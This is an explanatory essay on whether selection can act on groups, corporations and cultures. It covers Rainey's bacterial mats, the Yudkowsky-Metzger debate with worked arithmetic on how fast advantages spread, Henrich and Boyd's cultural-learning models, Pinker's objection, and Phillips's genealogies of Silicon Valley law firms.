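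It is harder to explain how a group starts to reproduce as a group. Reproduction is complicated, and natural selection would normally explain it, but groups that don't yet reproduce cannot undergo natural selection as groups. The microbiologist Paul Rainey proposes that the environment can make groups reproduce before they have evolved a way to do it themselves. Rainey (2023) sets out the idea in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* and applies it to partnerships of people and machines. His example is a pond with reeds. Bacteria in the pond need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there by growing as a mat around a reed. Each mat grows from one cell and eventually becomes so heavy that it sinks. A cell from another mat then colonises the empty reed.

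The bacteria can't form an organism, but the reeds stand apart, so the mats are separate. Mats die and cells disperse, so long-lived mats leave more descendant mats. New mats resemble their parents because they grow from a parent's cell, so mats meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Over time, cells that divide fast but sink their mat will lose out to cells that divide more slowly and hold it together. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding, and expects that mats may later evolve their own ways of reproducing and no longer need the reeds.

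His laboratory tested part of the idea with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, identical except that one glows green and the other red. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used these to start 60 new ones. In one treatment they chose at random, and in the other they chose the communities closest to yellow. The green strain grew slightly faster, and after 35 rounds of random choice every community was green. The communities selected for yellow still contained both strains.

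Like Muir's hens, these bacteria depended on people to keep the groups separate and decide which would reproduce. The experiment shows that selection among communities can hold back selection among cells, but not that the communities became individuals. Heredity between communities was also poor at first, since a sample of 100 cells from a balanced mixture may not be balanced. Rainey predicts that continued selection would favour cells that make communities resemble their parents more closely, so that heredity would itself evolve at the community level. If a mutant red cell interacted with green ones so that half of a community's offspring matched their parent, instead of one in ten, its descendants would soon take over.

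Fraternal groups such as mats are vulnerable to mutants that stop contributing and live off the rest. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes work with microbes in which such mutants became useful. Under the right ecological conditions, the cells that exploited the group also helped to found new groups, so they came to function as a germline and the mat cells as the soma. He cites experiments published in 2014, 2020 and 2025 in which microbial populations evolved multicellular life cycles of this general kind.

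A few cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, however, spread from one animal to another, and their cells have persisted as separate lineages long after the original animals died. These cells vary, reproduce and evolve by natural selection, at the expense of the bodies they infect.

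## Why might competing corporations not evolve?

Corporations compete, grow and die, like the cells of a transmissible cancer. Some also start new corporations, so we might expect them to evolve too. The programmer Perry Metzger thought that companies, societies and investment strategies all evolve. In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, a message to a mailing list, Metzger (2004) defended his earlier claim that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravitation. He argued that there will be selection pressure as long as resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics.

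Yudkowsky was on the other side of that exchange, and in 2007 he made Metzger's claim the target of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He accepts that corporations compete for limited resources, occasionally have offspring and sometimes die. His complaint is that Metzger only asks whether selection pressure exists, when the important question is how much of it there is. Yudkowsky lists what selection needs in order to produce complex adaptations, meaning features with many parts that depend on one another:

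- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between the characteristics and reproduction
- accurate inheritance of the characteristics over many generations
- frequent births, so that new members make up a significant share of the breeding population
- many rounds in which all of this stays true

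The first four requirements are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the other three concern accumulation. Yudkowsky had sent Metzger a similar list in 2004, but he presented it as the requirements for any "noticeable amount of selection pressure". That was too strict, partly because the list included limited resources. Lewontin's bacteria show that selection can happen without scarcity. The 2007 list is easier to defend because it drops scarcity, adds accurate inheritance and covers only complex adaptations.

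Metzger had answered the earlier list point by point. He wrote that many single-celled organisms evolve despite having no fixed lifespan. This doesn't refute the condition about births, because a cell that never ages can still starve or be eaten, and its death makes room for others. He also argued that advantages don't have to be large, because slight ones build up over time like compound interest. That is true, and one can calculate how long this takes.

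### How long a small advantage takes to spread

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, does the calculation for a gene. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 3% more children than everyone else, which is a large advantage for a mutation. If it spreads at all, the average time it takes to reach the whole population is

generations = 2 ln(N)/s

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage, here 0.03. For a population of 100,000, this gives 2 × 11.51/0.03, or about 768 generations.

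The formula comes from tracking the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which starts at about 1 to 100,000 and reaches about 100,000 to 1 when the mutation has almost taken over. The ratio therefore has to grow by a factor of N², or ten billion. Each generation multiplies it by 1.03, so this takes 2 ln(N)/ln(1.03) generations, or roughly 2 ln(N)/0.03. Population size makes little difference, since 500,000 individuals would need 875 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more, because halving it doubles the time.

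Most beneficial mutations never get that far. A new mutation starts in one individual, who may die childless for reasons unrelated to the mutation. If the number of children varies at random around an average of 1.03 (following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution), there is a 36% chance that the first carrier has none. Let p be the probability that the mutation escapes extinction. It dies out only if the line of every child dies out, which gives

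1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p)

For small s the solution is approximately p = 2s. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading to the whole population, and a 94% chance of disappearing.

Complex adaptations take longer because their parts usually have to spread one after another, whereas a programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once everyone has A, that chance rises to 10%. So B is unlikely to start spreading until A has become common, which may take a thousand generations.

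Yudkowsky estimates that corporations have had at most ten generations. Even if they copied themselves perfectly, he writes, they would be at most ten generations into the "RNA World", a hypothesised early stage of life in which RNA did the work that DNA and proteins do now. He doesn't explain the estimate. Joint-stock companies have existed for about four centuries, so ten generations would mean one every forty years. He says generations should be counted by how much of the population is newly created, so an industry that replaces 5% of its firms each year would complete one in twenty years. At that rate there would be twenty generations in four centuries, and even with ten-year generations there would be only forty.

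Corporations could have much larger advantages than 3%, but ten generations would still be very few. To take over a population of 100,000 firms in that time, one firm's descendants would have to leave ten times as many offspring as their rivals in every generation.

The comparison with genes is not entirely fair to business, though, as Yudkowsky's own example shows. If Henry Ford's cars had spread the way genes do, he would have had to sell one car, use the money to buy parts for 1.01 more, and carry on like that until he reached a million. In a real market, investors lend to a business with high returns, and other people set up businesses like it. The figure of 768 generations therefore shows how slow the process would be if firms had only their own reproduction to rely on, not how fast a good business practice spreads. People speed up the process by noticing that something works, which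 doesn't happen in selection among genes.

### Why poor copying sets a ceiling

Yudkowsky also doubts that corporations inherit enough of their traits to evolve. Much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, who cannot be copied into a new company. A corporation can influence the character of a company it spins off, but with far less precision than DNA copying, which makes about one error per hundred million bases per generation. If a corporation's great-great-grandchildren don't much resemble it, he argues, selection can accumulate for no more than about four generations, because the effects of anything earlier have faded.

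A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows why blurring matters so much. Let x be the average advantage of a population of firms over some fixed baseline, such as the performance of a firm set up by a newcomer with no experience. In each generation, selection adds an amount S to this advantage. The offspring then keep a fraction h of the total and lose the rest:

new x = h(x + S)

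The advantage grows at first, but as it grows, each generation has more to lose. It stops growing when the loss in copying equals the gain from selection, which happens at

x = hS/(1 − h)

| Fraction kept (h) | Gain after 10 generations | Gain after 1,000 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 S | 1 S | 1 S |
| 0.9 | 5.9 S | 9 S | 9 S |
| 0.99 | 9.5 S | 99 S | 99 S |
| 0.999 | 9.9 S | 632 S | 999 S |

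If offspring keep half of the advantage, the limit on the total gain from selection is what it adds in a single generation. After four generations, only a sixteenth of any particular gain is left, which is roughly the blurring that Yudkowsky had in mind. If offspring keep 99.9%, the limit is 999 times as high. In the Price equation, this limit is reached when the transmission term cancels the selection term.

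The table also shows that better copying would not have helped corporations much so far. Over ten generations, raising h from 0.9 to 0.999 less than doubles the gain, and perfect copying would bring it only to 10 S. Fidelity makes a much larger difference over a thousand generations, but corporations haven't had that many. Answering one of Yudkowsky's two objections would therefore not answer the other.

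The model's weakest assumption is that a badly copied firm always falls back to the same baseline. If newcomers can learn from existing firms, that baseline may rise over time, and the total gain need not level off. Critics of the requirement for accurate copying have other replies too, so the limit on total gain holds for one kind of inheritance but not all.

### What bankruptcy can explain

Incompetent corporations go bankrupt, so existing firms should be better run on average than new ones. Yudkowsky regards this as one-off selection, like the disappearance of short-lived stars. Suppose people start 100 firms, and 50 of them are well run. If 10 of the well-run firms and 40 of the others fail, 40 of the 50 survivors, or 80%, are well run. But if the next 100 founders start from scratch, only half of their firms will be well run again. Bankruptcy can therefore keep the average firm better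 than it would otherwise be for centuries, without making the best firms any better.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, makes the same point in terms of information. One bit eliminates half of the possibilities. If two parents have sixteen offspring and only two of those survive and breed, one in eight gets through, which amounts to three bits of selection. For mammals he puts the real figure at around one bit per generation, because luck also affects which offspring survive.

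If half of all firms failed in each generation, always because their designs were worse, ten generations of selection would supply ten bits of information, enough to pick one design out of 1,024. Yudkowsky thinks that the complex features of corporations take hundreds of bits to specify. A feature that takes 300 bits is one possibility among more than 10⁹⁰, so selection by bankruptcy among random variants could not have produced it. In his account, people's designs supply a thousand bits, and the firm's survival or failure adds a handful more.

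In the same post about evolution's speed limit, Yudkowsky also tried to prove that the human genome could contain at most about 25 megabytes of meaningful information. He acknowledges in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that computer simulations failed to support the argument, though he still thinks some limit probably exists. One bit per generation therefore shouldn't be treated as a law, but the case about corporations can tolerate a large error, because even at five bits per generation, ten generations would supply only 50 bits.

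### Gwern on firms that cannot copy themselves

The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further than Yudkowsky in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Gwern argues that corporations vary and the market selects among them, but they do not replicate. A bacterium divides into two cells that are hard to tell apart, whereas a division spun off from a large corporation may have none of what made the parent successful. A company that the corporation buys tends to keep its old character. Many corporations struggle to preserve even their own culture as they grow, become sluggish, and eventually lose their business to a newcomer, sometimes one founded by a student.

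Gwern thinks that if corporations replicated, an outstanding company of fifty years ago would have sent copies of itself into one industry after another until nearly every firm was its descendant. More efficient mutants would then have displaced those descendants. Nothing like this has happened, although some firms remain much more efficient than others for long periods.

The missing takeover is weaker evidence than it seems. Competition law or the difficulty of running a business in an unfamiliar industry might have prevented it. Easy imitation would prevent it too, because if rivals could quickly copy the best firm, its methods would spread without giving its descendants an advantage. The lasting gaps in efficiency count against this explanation, since easy copying should have closed them. Gwern also claims that, leaving aside new technology, the average corporation is little more efficient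 than it was fifty years ago. That would be hard to test, because firms often change their management to use new technology.

Gwern applies similar reasoning to whole cultures. Large cultures rarely die out, their survival depends little on most of their thousands of practices, and those practices change quickly as fashions and neighbours change. Any selection would mostly go into removing errors, with little left over for improvements, as the ceiling implies when h is low.

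Companies still do very complicated things, which Gwern explains as learning at two levels. If a business's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, its managers would make millions of decisions over many years and get one bit of information about all of them at the end. If the company failed, the cause might have been the accountant, the choice of city, too little research or a war abroad. Across many companies, good decisions would become more common among the survivors, but learning this way is very slow and expensive.

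People inside a firm can learn much faster. They can watch sales, compare branches, run experiments and use software to plan deliveries. But these internal measures can be wrong. A firm may gain users every day and lose money on each one. Firms learn little from bankruptcy, but it is hard to game, and it eventually removes those whose internal measures have drifted too far from profit. This can be slow. The American retailer Sears declined for decades before going bankrupt. Gwern calls the slow check of bankruptcy the "outer" level and the fast learning inside the firm the "inner" level.

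Gwern's example from AI is a group of thirty game-playing agents that DeepMind researchers described in 2018. The agents learned to play capture the flag, in which each team tries to take the other's flag. During matches, each agent learned from frequent internal rewards for events such as capturing flags. Those rewards were only a rough guide to winning, since an agent could collect points and still lose the match. So the researchers added a second level, which adjusted the rewards by replacing agents that did badly with altered copies of agents that did well.

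A computer can copy a winning agent exactly, but when a firm fails in a market, nothing replaces it with a slightly altered copy of the industry's best firm. Gwern therefore expects competition between firms to maintain a baseline, or perhaps bring modest improvement, while people do most of the learning inside firms.

This obstacle would disappear if companies no longer consisted of people. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, builds on Gwern's argument and imagines companies in which AI does all the work, including the management. Such a company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that already works well together, and use the copies as the template for a new firm. Patel was only 25% sure that such firms would work roughly this way. He expects profit and loss to remain the external check on these firms, since a very large firm that relies on internal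 planning could lose touch with its market.

### What the argument leaves possible

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about complex adaptations, so selection may still have some effect on populations of firms, and some of Metzger's examples concern simpler changes. Metzger pointed out that Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals produced astounding changes within about six to twelve generations, close to the number Yudkowsky allows corporations. But unlike corporations, animals inherit through DNA, and the experimenters chose which ones bred. The changes probably also drew mostly on variation the animals already had. Ten generations can therefore be enough to make a population tamer, but not to produce a complex adaptation such as a new organ.

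Simple changes can still matter. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of settlers spreading through space, a few of whom use up resources recklessly to expand faster. Selection might never make these settlers more complex, but their type could still come to dominate the frontier. Something similar could happen in a market even if no firm has offspring. If firms with a certain habit have 1% of an industry's sales, and their sales grow by a factor of 1.2 each year relative to everyone else's, they will have half of the industry in about 25 years. The firms only have to keep the habit for that long. The change would be important if the habit were, say, cutting corners on safety.

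Metzger and Yudkowsky agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Metzger expected that future competitors would design their descendants instead of relying on blind mutation, and that competition would then eliminate some of the designs. Yudkowsky describes corporations in nearly the same way, with people proposing designs and bankruptcy eliminating some of them. But he gives the designers almost all of the credit, and his arithmetic supports this. It is less clear that conditions meant for evolution by blind mutation should also apply when intelligent people produce the variation.

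Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong unit. Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth* treats the business plan, broadly meaning a way of doing business, as the unit of selection. A business plan doesn't need a parent company, because a stranger can copy it, and it can outlive the firm that first used it. Yudkowsky's remark that chief executives cannot divide therefore doesn't apply to business plans, but he also required accurate copying, and a third commenter doubted that anything as vague as a business model could be copied accurately enough.

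## Can selection work without exact copying?

People copy business models, recipes and religious beliefs less exactly than cells copy DNA, because a learner sees only what others do and has to guess the idea behind it. Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer, who study culture and the mind, argued that copying this poor leaves selection little power to keep a tradition stable or improve it. Yudkowsky requires accurate inheritance for much the same reason. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, the anthropologists Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted for the sake of argument that people copy badly, and built three mathematical models to show that weak selection doesn't follow.

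### Learning from several people at once

Suppose a village has two ways of making fishing nets, A and B, and anyone who watches a net-maker mistakes one method for the other 20% of the time. If everyone uses A and each learner watches one person, only 80% of the next generation will use A. In the generation after that, 68% will, and before long the village will be split almost evenly.

Now let each learner watch five people and adopt the method that most of them seem to use. While the whole village uses A, a learner goes wrong only by misreading at least three of the five, and the chance of that is

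10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or about 6%. With ten people to watch, Henrich and Boyd found that the same 20% misreading produces an error of only about 2% in the population. Some slippage remains. In the five-person village a few learners do pick up B, later learners see them, and the share using A settles at about 85%. But it stays there, even though individuals copy as badly as before.

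Copying the majority also keeps groups different, which group selection needs. Imagine that 80% of people in one village use method A, and 20% do in another. If learners follow the majority of five people, the villages move to about 85% and 15%. If 2% of each village then moves to the other every generation, the outcome depends on how people learn. If each learner copied one person perfectly, the gap between the villages would halve every 17 generations and eventually close. With the error-prone majority rule, the villages settle at about 79% and 21%, because most children of newcomers take up the local method. In this example, the difference disappears if more than about 5.6% of each village moves per generation. Genetic differences between groups have no such protection from migration, which is one reason to expect more group selection on customs than on genes.

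But conformity also protects bad methods. Suppose A is the better method but only 15% of a village uses it, and learners prefer to watch successful people. If A's users are twice as likely to be watched, A rises to 25% in one generation, then to 38%, 56% and 73% over the next three. If they are only 5% more likely to be watched, A stops spreading at about 18%. If each learner instead copied one person exactly, A would eventually spread to the whole village even with the 5% advantage.

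Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that selection on culture has to be strong enough to overcome conformity and error, whereas natural selection on genes can build on tiny advantages over millions of years. They expect that cultural selection usually is strong enough, because people notice success and imitate it within years or decades. Their argument that selection can work without exact copying therefore applies best to large advantages that other people can see.

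### Copying without any exact copies

The village had only two methods to choose from, but many traits vary continuously. Henrich and Boyd's example is sharecropping in Illinois, where a farmer pays for land with part of the crop. The split could be anything, but nearly all contracts give the landowner either half or two-thirds, perhaps because simple ratios are easier to remember. Someone who sees a more complicated split tends to remember it as the nearest simple one. In the model, this bias corrects copying errors so well that the population soon has only two kinds of contract, and a weak preference for imitating people who use one of them determines which one prevails.

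Their last model has no exact copies at all. Everyone in a population of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person, say the best canoe-maker. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount that depends on β, so a few turn out better through luck or a fortunate mistake. The average skill then changes in each round by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

In Henrich's model of cultural learning, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most copies are worse than the original. Larger populations do better because they are more likely to include a lucky copy that surpasses the original, which everyone then tries to imitate. The population size needed depends on α, how far a typical copy falls short, and β, how much copies vary. If α is five times β, average skill improves as long as there are at least 84 learners. If α is seven times β, it takes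 at least 616. Henrich has used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology after their population fell.

The ceiling described in the previous section doesn't apply here, because the loss α stays the same as people become more skilled, instead of growing with the gain. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the skill. If a complicated canoe is harder to copy than a simple one, α will rise as canoes improve, and progress will stop when the loss equals the gain. Progress also requires that learners can tell who is best.

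### Do cultures replace one another?

Cultural group selection happens when customs spread because the groups that have them survive, grow or attract imitators more than other groups do. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates two of these routes with gangs of lobster fishers. Neighbouring gangs can see the antennas on a gang's boats and imitate its use of radio. A good bookkeeping system is invisible from outside, but it could spread if gangs without one tended to fail.

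In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of peoples in New Guinea to test whether groups die out often enough for cultural group selection to matter. According to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups went extinct per 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans went extinct per generation. Typically, a clan ended when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to relatives in other clans.

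These rates give a rough upper limit on how fast a custom could spread by extinction alone. Suppose that only groups without the custom die out, at the median rate, and that the surviving groups of both kinds split to fill the gaps. The ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, per generation. At that rate, the custom takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to go from 10% of groups to 90%. It would take about 300 years at the highest extinction rate and nearly 7,000 at the lowest. Groups with the custom will sometimes die out too, so the real spread would be slower. A custom that spreads through a region within a lifetime must therefore have done so in some other way.

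The New Guinea records show how often groups disappeared, but Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) acknowledge that they contain little information about which customs might have helped the winners. They consider the Nuer and Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, a more informative case. Nuer marriage payments held larger tribes together, so the Nuer could send more fighters into disputes, and they expanded rapidly into Dinka land in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many Dinka survived and joined Nuer tribes. Such mergers mix the two peoples' genes, but their customs can stay distinct if the newcomers adopt those of their hosts.

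Turchin has a different reservation about New Guinea. Warring clans usually belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. The island still has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that whole cultures rarely replaced one another. When the groups that fight are culturally alike, fighting can be intense without causing much selection between cultures.

### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that applying natural selection to human societies is a loose metaphor. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), he argues that groups would have to copy themselves by budding or splitting, pass on their traits faithfully apart from blind mutations, and compete over how many descendant groups they leave for the process to be real. He finds that the cases people cite meet none of these conditions.

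Pinker argues that group selection, when applied to history, measures success by a group's size or influence rather than by how many copies it leaves. Monotheistic religions have more followers and territory than polytheistic ones, but nobody claims that there are more monotheistic religions. Similarly, the Roman Empire took over most of the ancient world itself, rather than producing a line of slightly altered empires that eventually outnumbered all the others. New customs and institutions also usually come from people trying to solve a problem, so the design may already exist before selection begins. Pinker concludes that "group selection" adds little to the historian's observation that some societies had traits that helped them expand. He has no objection to applying Darwin's theory to genetic algorithms, in which a computer copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the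 better ones.

Joseph Henrich replied that cultural models don't need replicators. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book, which founded much of the field, 19 allow continuous traits and any amount of copying error. Some early models also let people improve customs through insight, so variation need not be blind. Henrich regards group selection as a method of accounting, like choosing coordinates to calculate a satellite's orbit, and sees no reason to ban a method that makes some problems easier. He also thinks it has led researchers to evidence they would otherwise have missed. A team studied 17 camps of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and found, by his account, that willingness to cooperate varied much more between camps than within them, the opposite of what older genetic models had led biologists to expect.

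Some of this dispute is about words. Collins observes in *Labelling cultural group selection* that many of the published replies to Pinker can't be reconciled because they are about different things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Richerson's reply got the details right but caused confusion by calling the process cultural group selection.

Pinker has the better case against the claim that societies evolve as organisms do. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that societies typically do not reproduce as autonomous units, so they lack what a transition in individuality requires. He draws on the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes selection for lasting, for growing and for reproducing. McShea holds that only selection for reproducing builds complex adaptations, and that human societies probably evolve mainly by lasting and growing.

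A custom can spread and improve even if the society that has it leaves no offspring. Researchers still dispute how much of a custom's good design comes from selection and how much from thought. Pinker credits inventive people. Henrich argues that people have complex cultures because they copy whoever is successful, often against their own judgement. Smith (2020) reviews the evidence in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* and accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that conformity keeps them different. People seem to evaluate norms and reshape them in their own interest, and the changes often benefit the group as well. To the extent that Smith is right, selection explains less of the design.

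### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson worries that cultural evolution works less well than it used to. He thinks it requires a variety of cultures, selection among them, and drift that isn't too fast. By drift he means cultural change for reasons other than selection, while biologists use the word more narrowly for change due to chance. Hanson thinks the world now has a few very large cultures that rarely fail, so there is too little variety and selection to correct harmful changes.

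On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers how to restart the process. Society could collapse into the harsh conditions of earlier centuries, which would restore selection, or split into many insular units, which would restore variety. He dismisses both as terrible or infeasible. He would rather people steer culture deliberately, by learning to manage it (perhaps starting with corporate cultures), building more competent governments, and valuing adaptation more. He admits that changing people's values would be the hardest part.

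The village example gives some support to the worry. Conformity preserves common customs, including harmful ones. If a harmful custom becomes common in one of many villages, the others may outcompete that village, but a single village would have no competitors. Hanson's diagnosis, however, needs measurements of how much cultures differ and how often they fail, and the New Guinea figures show that these are hard to interpret even for small clans. His remedy also would not rely on natural selection to produce improvement, because people would choose the direction of change.

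### Selection without reproduction

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard goes further than Henrich and Boyd and questions whether selection needs reproduction at all. In 2008 he proposed measuring fitness by how well a lineage persists instead of by how many offspring its members have. He was thinking partly of clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems, for which counting offspring can be misleading. A grove of aspens may be a single plant, with hundreds of trunks growing from shared roots. If it adds trunks where conditions are good and loses them where conditions are bad, it can spread across a valley and outlast its neighbours without producing any separate offspring.

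On this view, a society or a company could be fit simply because it keeps going. It is hard to separate this from one-off selection, since a long-lived star also keeps going. The aspen differs from the star because it changes as it grows, and those changes affect how it does later. McShea's point about lasting and growing still applies, however, and persistence alone doesn't explain how a complex adaptation would arise.

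Papale, Kulish and colleagues built a computer model in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) to show that selection can work among things that have no parents. They replace heredity with "memory", which means that the mix of types in a population stays fairly stable over time, for whatever reason. Reproduction is one way to achieve this. Another is niche construction, in which living things alter their surroundings in ways that help them. For example, beavers build dams, and their young inherit the resulting pond as well as their parents' genes.

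As in the pond example, the model's environment carries changes from one generation to the next, but its units have no parents. There are two types of unit, A and B, which could stand for two kinds of molecule in the pores of a rock. The local environment produces each type at random, at a certain rate. Units don't produce other units, but they can alter their environment so that it produces more of their own type in future. At regular intervals an extinction wipes out every unit but leaves the alterations in place, so one generation can influence the next only through the environment.

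In the first runs, the environment initially produced B at twice the rate of A, but only A could alter the environment. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B could also alter the environment, half as effectively as A, B led at first and A overtook it later. This took much longer with limited resources, and it took more than a dozen extinctions for A to become about as common as it had quickly become when only A could alter the environment.

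Papale and colleagues then tested A against a more durable rival, B, which lasted 20 time steps to A's 10. If neither altered the environment, B dominated. If only A did, A soon took over. When both did and A was twice as effective, the two ended up about equally common, and doubling A's effectiveness again let it dominate. Durability and niche construction can therefore offset each other, so fitness doesn't depend only on how long something lasts.

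The last runs used a 10-by-10 grid of environments, only one of which produced A at the start. The extinctions were not quite total, because each unit had a 1% chance of escaping to a neighbouring environment and altering it. B again lasted twice as long, but only A could alter its surroundings. A dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had taken it over almost completely after 35.

The model shows that a type can spread because of its own effects even when no unit has offspring, but it may still involve inheritance. Each environment carries a record of which type has altered it, and the record persists through every extinction. On the grid, escaping units also spread that record to new places, and Papale and colleagues describe environments dominated by A as multiplying. One could argue that inheritance occurs in the environments rather than in the units. The record would then need to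 be preserved faithfully, since fading between extinctions would limit how much A could gain. Papale and colleagues leave the effect of such fading to future work.

The paper also acknowledges a larger gap. Its model starts with A and B and never adds a mutation, so it can explain why one existing type becomes more common than another, but not how a new and more complicated type arises. The paper says that for selection to explain new traits, the population must be regenerated repeatedly so that small variations can accumulate, and that future models should include this. For now, the result answers Lewontin's list of conditions for selection, but not Yudkowsky's longer list for complex adaptations.

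Papale and colleagues mention corporations among the things that might evolve this way. A carmaker that goes bankrupt without founding another company may still leave behind parts suppliers and trained mechanics, which make it easier for someone else to start a carmaker. That could make carmakers more common, but cars would improve only if there were also a source of new designs and some way for later firms to keep the good ones.

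## What do firms inherit from other firms?

A new carmaker can inherit a good design if its founder worked on that design at an earlier carmaker. In some industries, many founders come from other firms in the same industry, and they bring working habits, contacts and customers with them. Yudkowsky reasoned in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that a corporation's child can't resemble its parents much, and Gwern denied that firms replicate at all. Neither measured the resemblance, but sociologists and economists have tried to by tracing who left which firm to start another.

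### Routines as genes

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that routines serve as a firm's genes. A routine is a repeatable way of doing things, such as how a bank checks loan applications or a factory decides when to reorder parts. Nelson and Winter argued that routines persist while employees come and go, and that a new plant gets many of its routines from the plants its owner already runs. Firms with profitable routines grow, so those routines account for more of the industry. When profits fall too low, managers search for better routines, which is the theory's counterpart of mutation.

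Unlike a gene, a routine can change during a firm's life, and the firm then passes on the changed version. Nelson and Winter accepted this and called their theory Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire. Lewontin's conditions allow this kind of inheritance. A more serious difficulty is that much of a routine is hard to write down. The routine depends on people who are used to working together, so a rival that hires one of them gets only part of it.

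Hodgson and Knudsen refined the proposal in 2004 by using Hull's two roles, treating routines as the replicators and the firm as the interactor that succeeds or fails as a whole. Firms' inability to copy themselves then matters less, because interactors don't have to. But this view requires evidence that routines pass from firm to firm accurately enough.

Eric Beinhocker proposes a larger unit than the routine, the business plan, which combines technologies, ways of organising people and a strategy. Selection acts on any component that makes one business do better than another. The objection remains that outsiders copy such plans loosely, so an imitation may fail because the plan was bad or because it was copied badly. An employee who leaves to start a rival firm has seen much more of the original, so firms founded this way are the best place to look for heredity.

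### Fifty years of Silicon Valley law firms

*A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) followed every law partnership in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. An annual directory of lawyers showed when each firm appeared, who its founders were, where they had worked before and when the firm disappeared. The number of partnerships grew from six to 209. Of the 513 that existed during that time, 137 were offspring, meaning that at least one founder had worked at another Silicon Valley firm within the previous three years.

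During their first six years, offspring had an annual risk of failure about 38% lower than firms whose founders had no such experience. After that there was no clear difference, as one might expect if a good start matters most while a firm is young.

In the year that lawyers left to start a new firm, the parent firm's risk of failure was about four times what it would otherwise have been, and the extra risk faded over the following years. The estimate allows for the ordinary effect of losing staff, because Phillips also counted lawyers who left for other reasons. The risk rose more when the two firms competed more closely. It was about one and a half times as high if the offspring worked in no more than a quarter of its parent's areas of law, and about seven times as high if it worked in more than half of them.

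Reproducing can also severely harm animals, so the harm to parent firms doesn't rule out selection. Spinouts may not always harm their parents, either. *When Do Spinouts Enhance Parent Firm Performance?* (Ioannou, 2014), a study of American carmakers, points to evidence that new firms founded by ex-employees can be associated with better performance by the parent.

Phillips found that an offspring firm's risk of failure was roughly twice as high if its parent had failed in the three years before the offspring opened. He concluded that founders carry bad practices with them as well as good ones. He also considered whether a bitter split had damaged both firms, but in that case the offspring should have been most at risk when young, and they weren't.

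But a lawyer who leaves a failing firm may also have few clients, or may not be a very good lawyer. Phillips acknowledges that he couldn't fully separate routines from resources, because he had no reliable data on which clients moved with the founders. Two of his other findings favour routines. Coming from a large firm helped only lower-ranking founders, and it slightly raised the risk of failure for founders who had been name partners (partners senior enough to have their names in the firm's title), although name partners generally did best. If resources explained the founders' success, name partners should have gained most from leaving a large firm, because they would have had the best contacts there. Phillips argues that name partners were the most committed to routines that suited a big bureaucratic firm and not a small new one.

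Firms with two or more parents also failed more often than firms with one. Having several parents should bring a firm more clients and contacts, but also incompatible ways of working. Only 19 firms had more than one parent, so the evidence is weak.

### A trait that founders passed on

Survival is an indirect way to study inheritance, since many traits affect it. *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips, 2005) examined one practice, the promotion of women to partner, in 134 offspring law firms. Founders were more likely to promote a woman in the new firm if their old firm had women partners for more of its history, and less likely if it had long employed women only as junior lawyers.

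Another explanation is that people who favour promoting women choose to work at firms that do so, and later run their own firms the same way. Phillips therefore recorded the share of women at each rank at the parent firm in the year the founder joined. These shares predicted what founders did later, so some founders probably had chosen like-minded employers. The parent's longer history still mattered after he controlled for these shares. Its recent history mattered more than its distant past, which fits Nelson and Winter's view that firms pass on routines they have changed.

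The evidence is thin. The firms promoted women to partner in only about 2% of the years Phillips observed, so the estimates rest on fewer than twenty promotions. He also didn't observe the routines themselves, such as how a firm distributes work or treats maternity leave. The result shows that offspring firms resemble their parents in one respect, but not exactly what the parents pass on.

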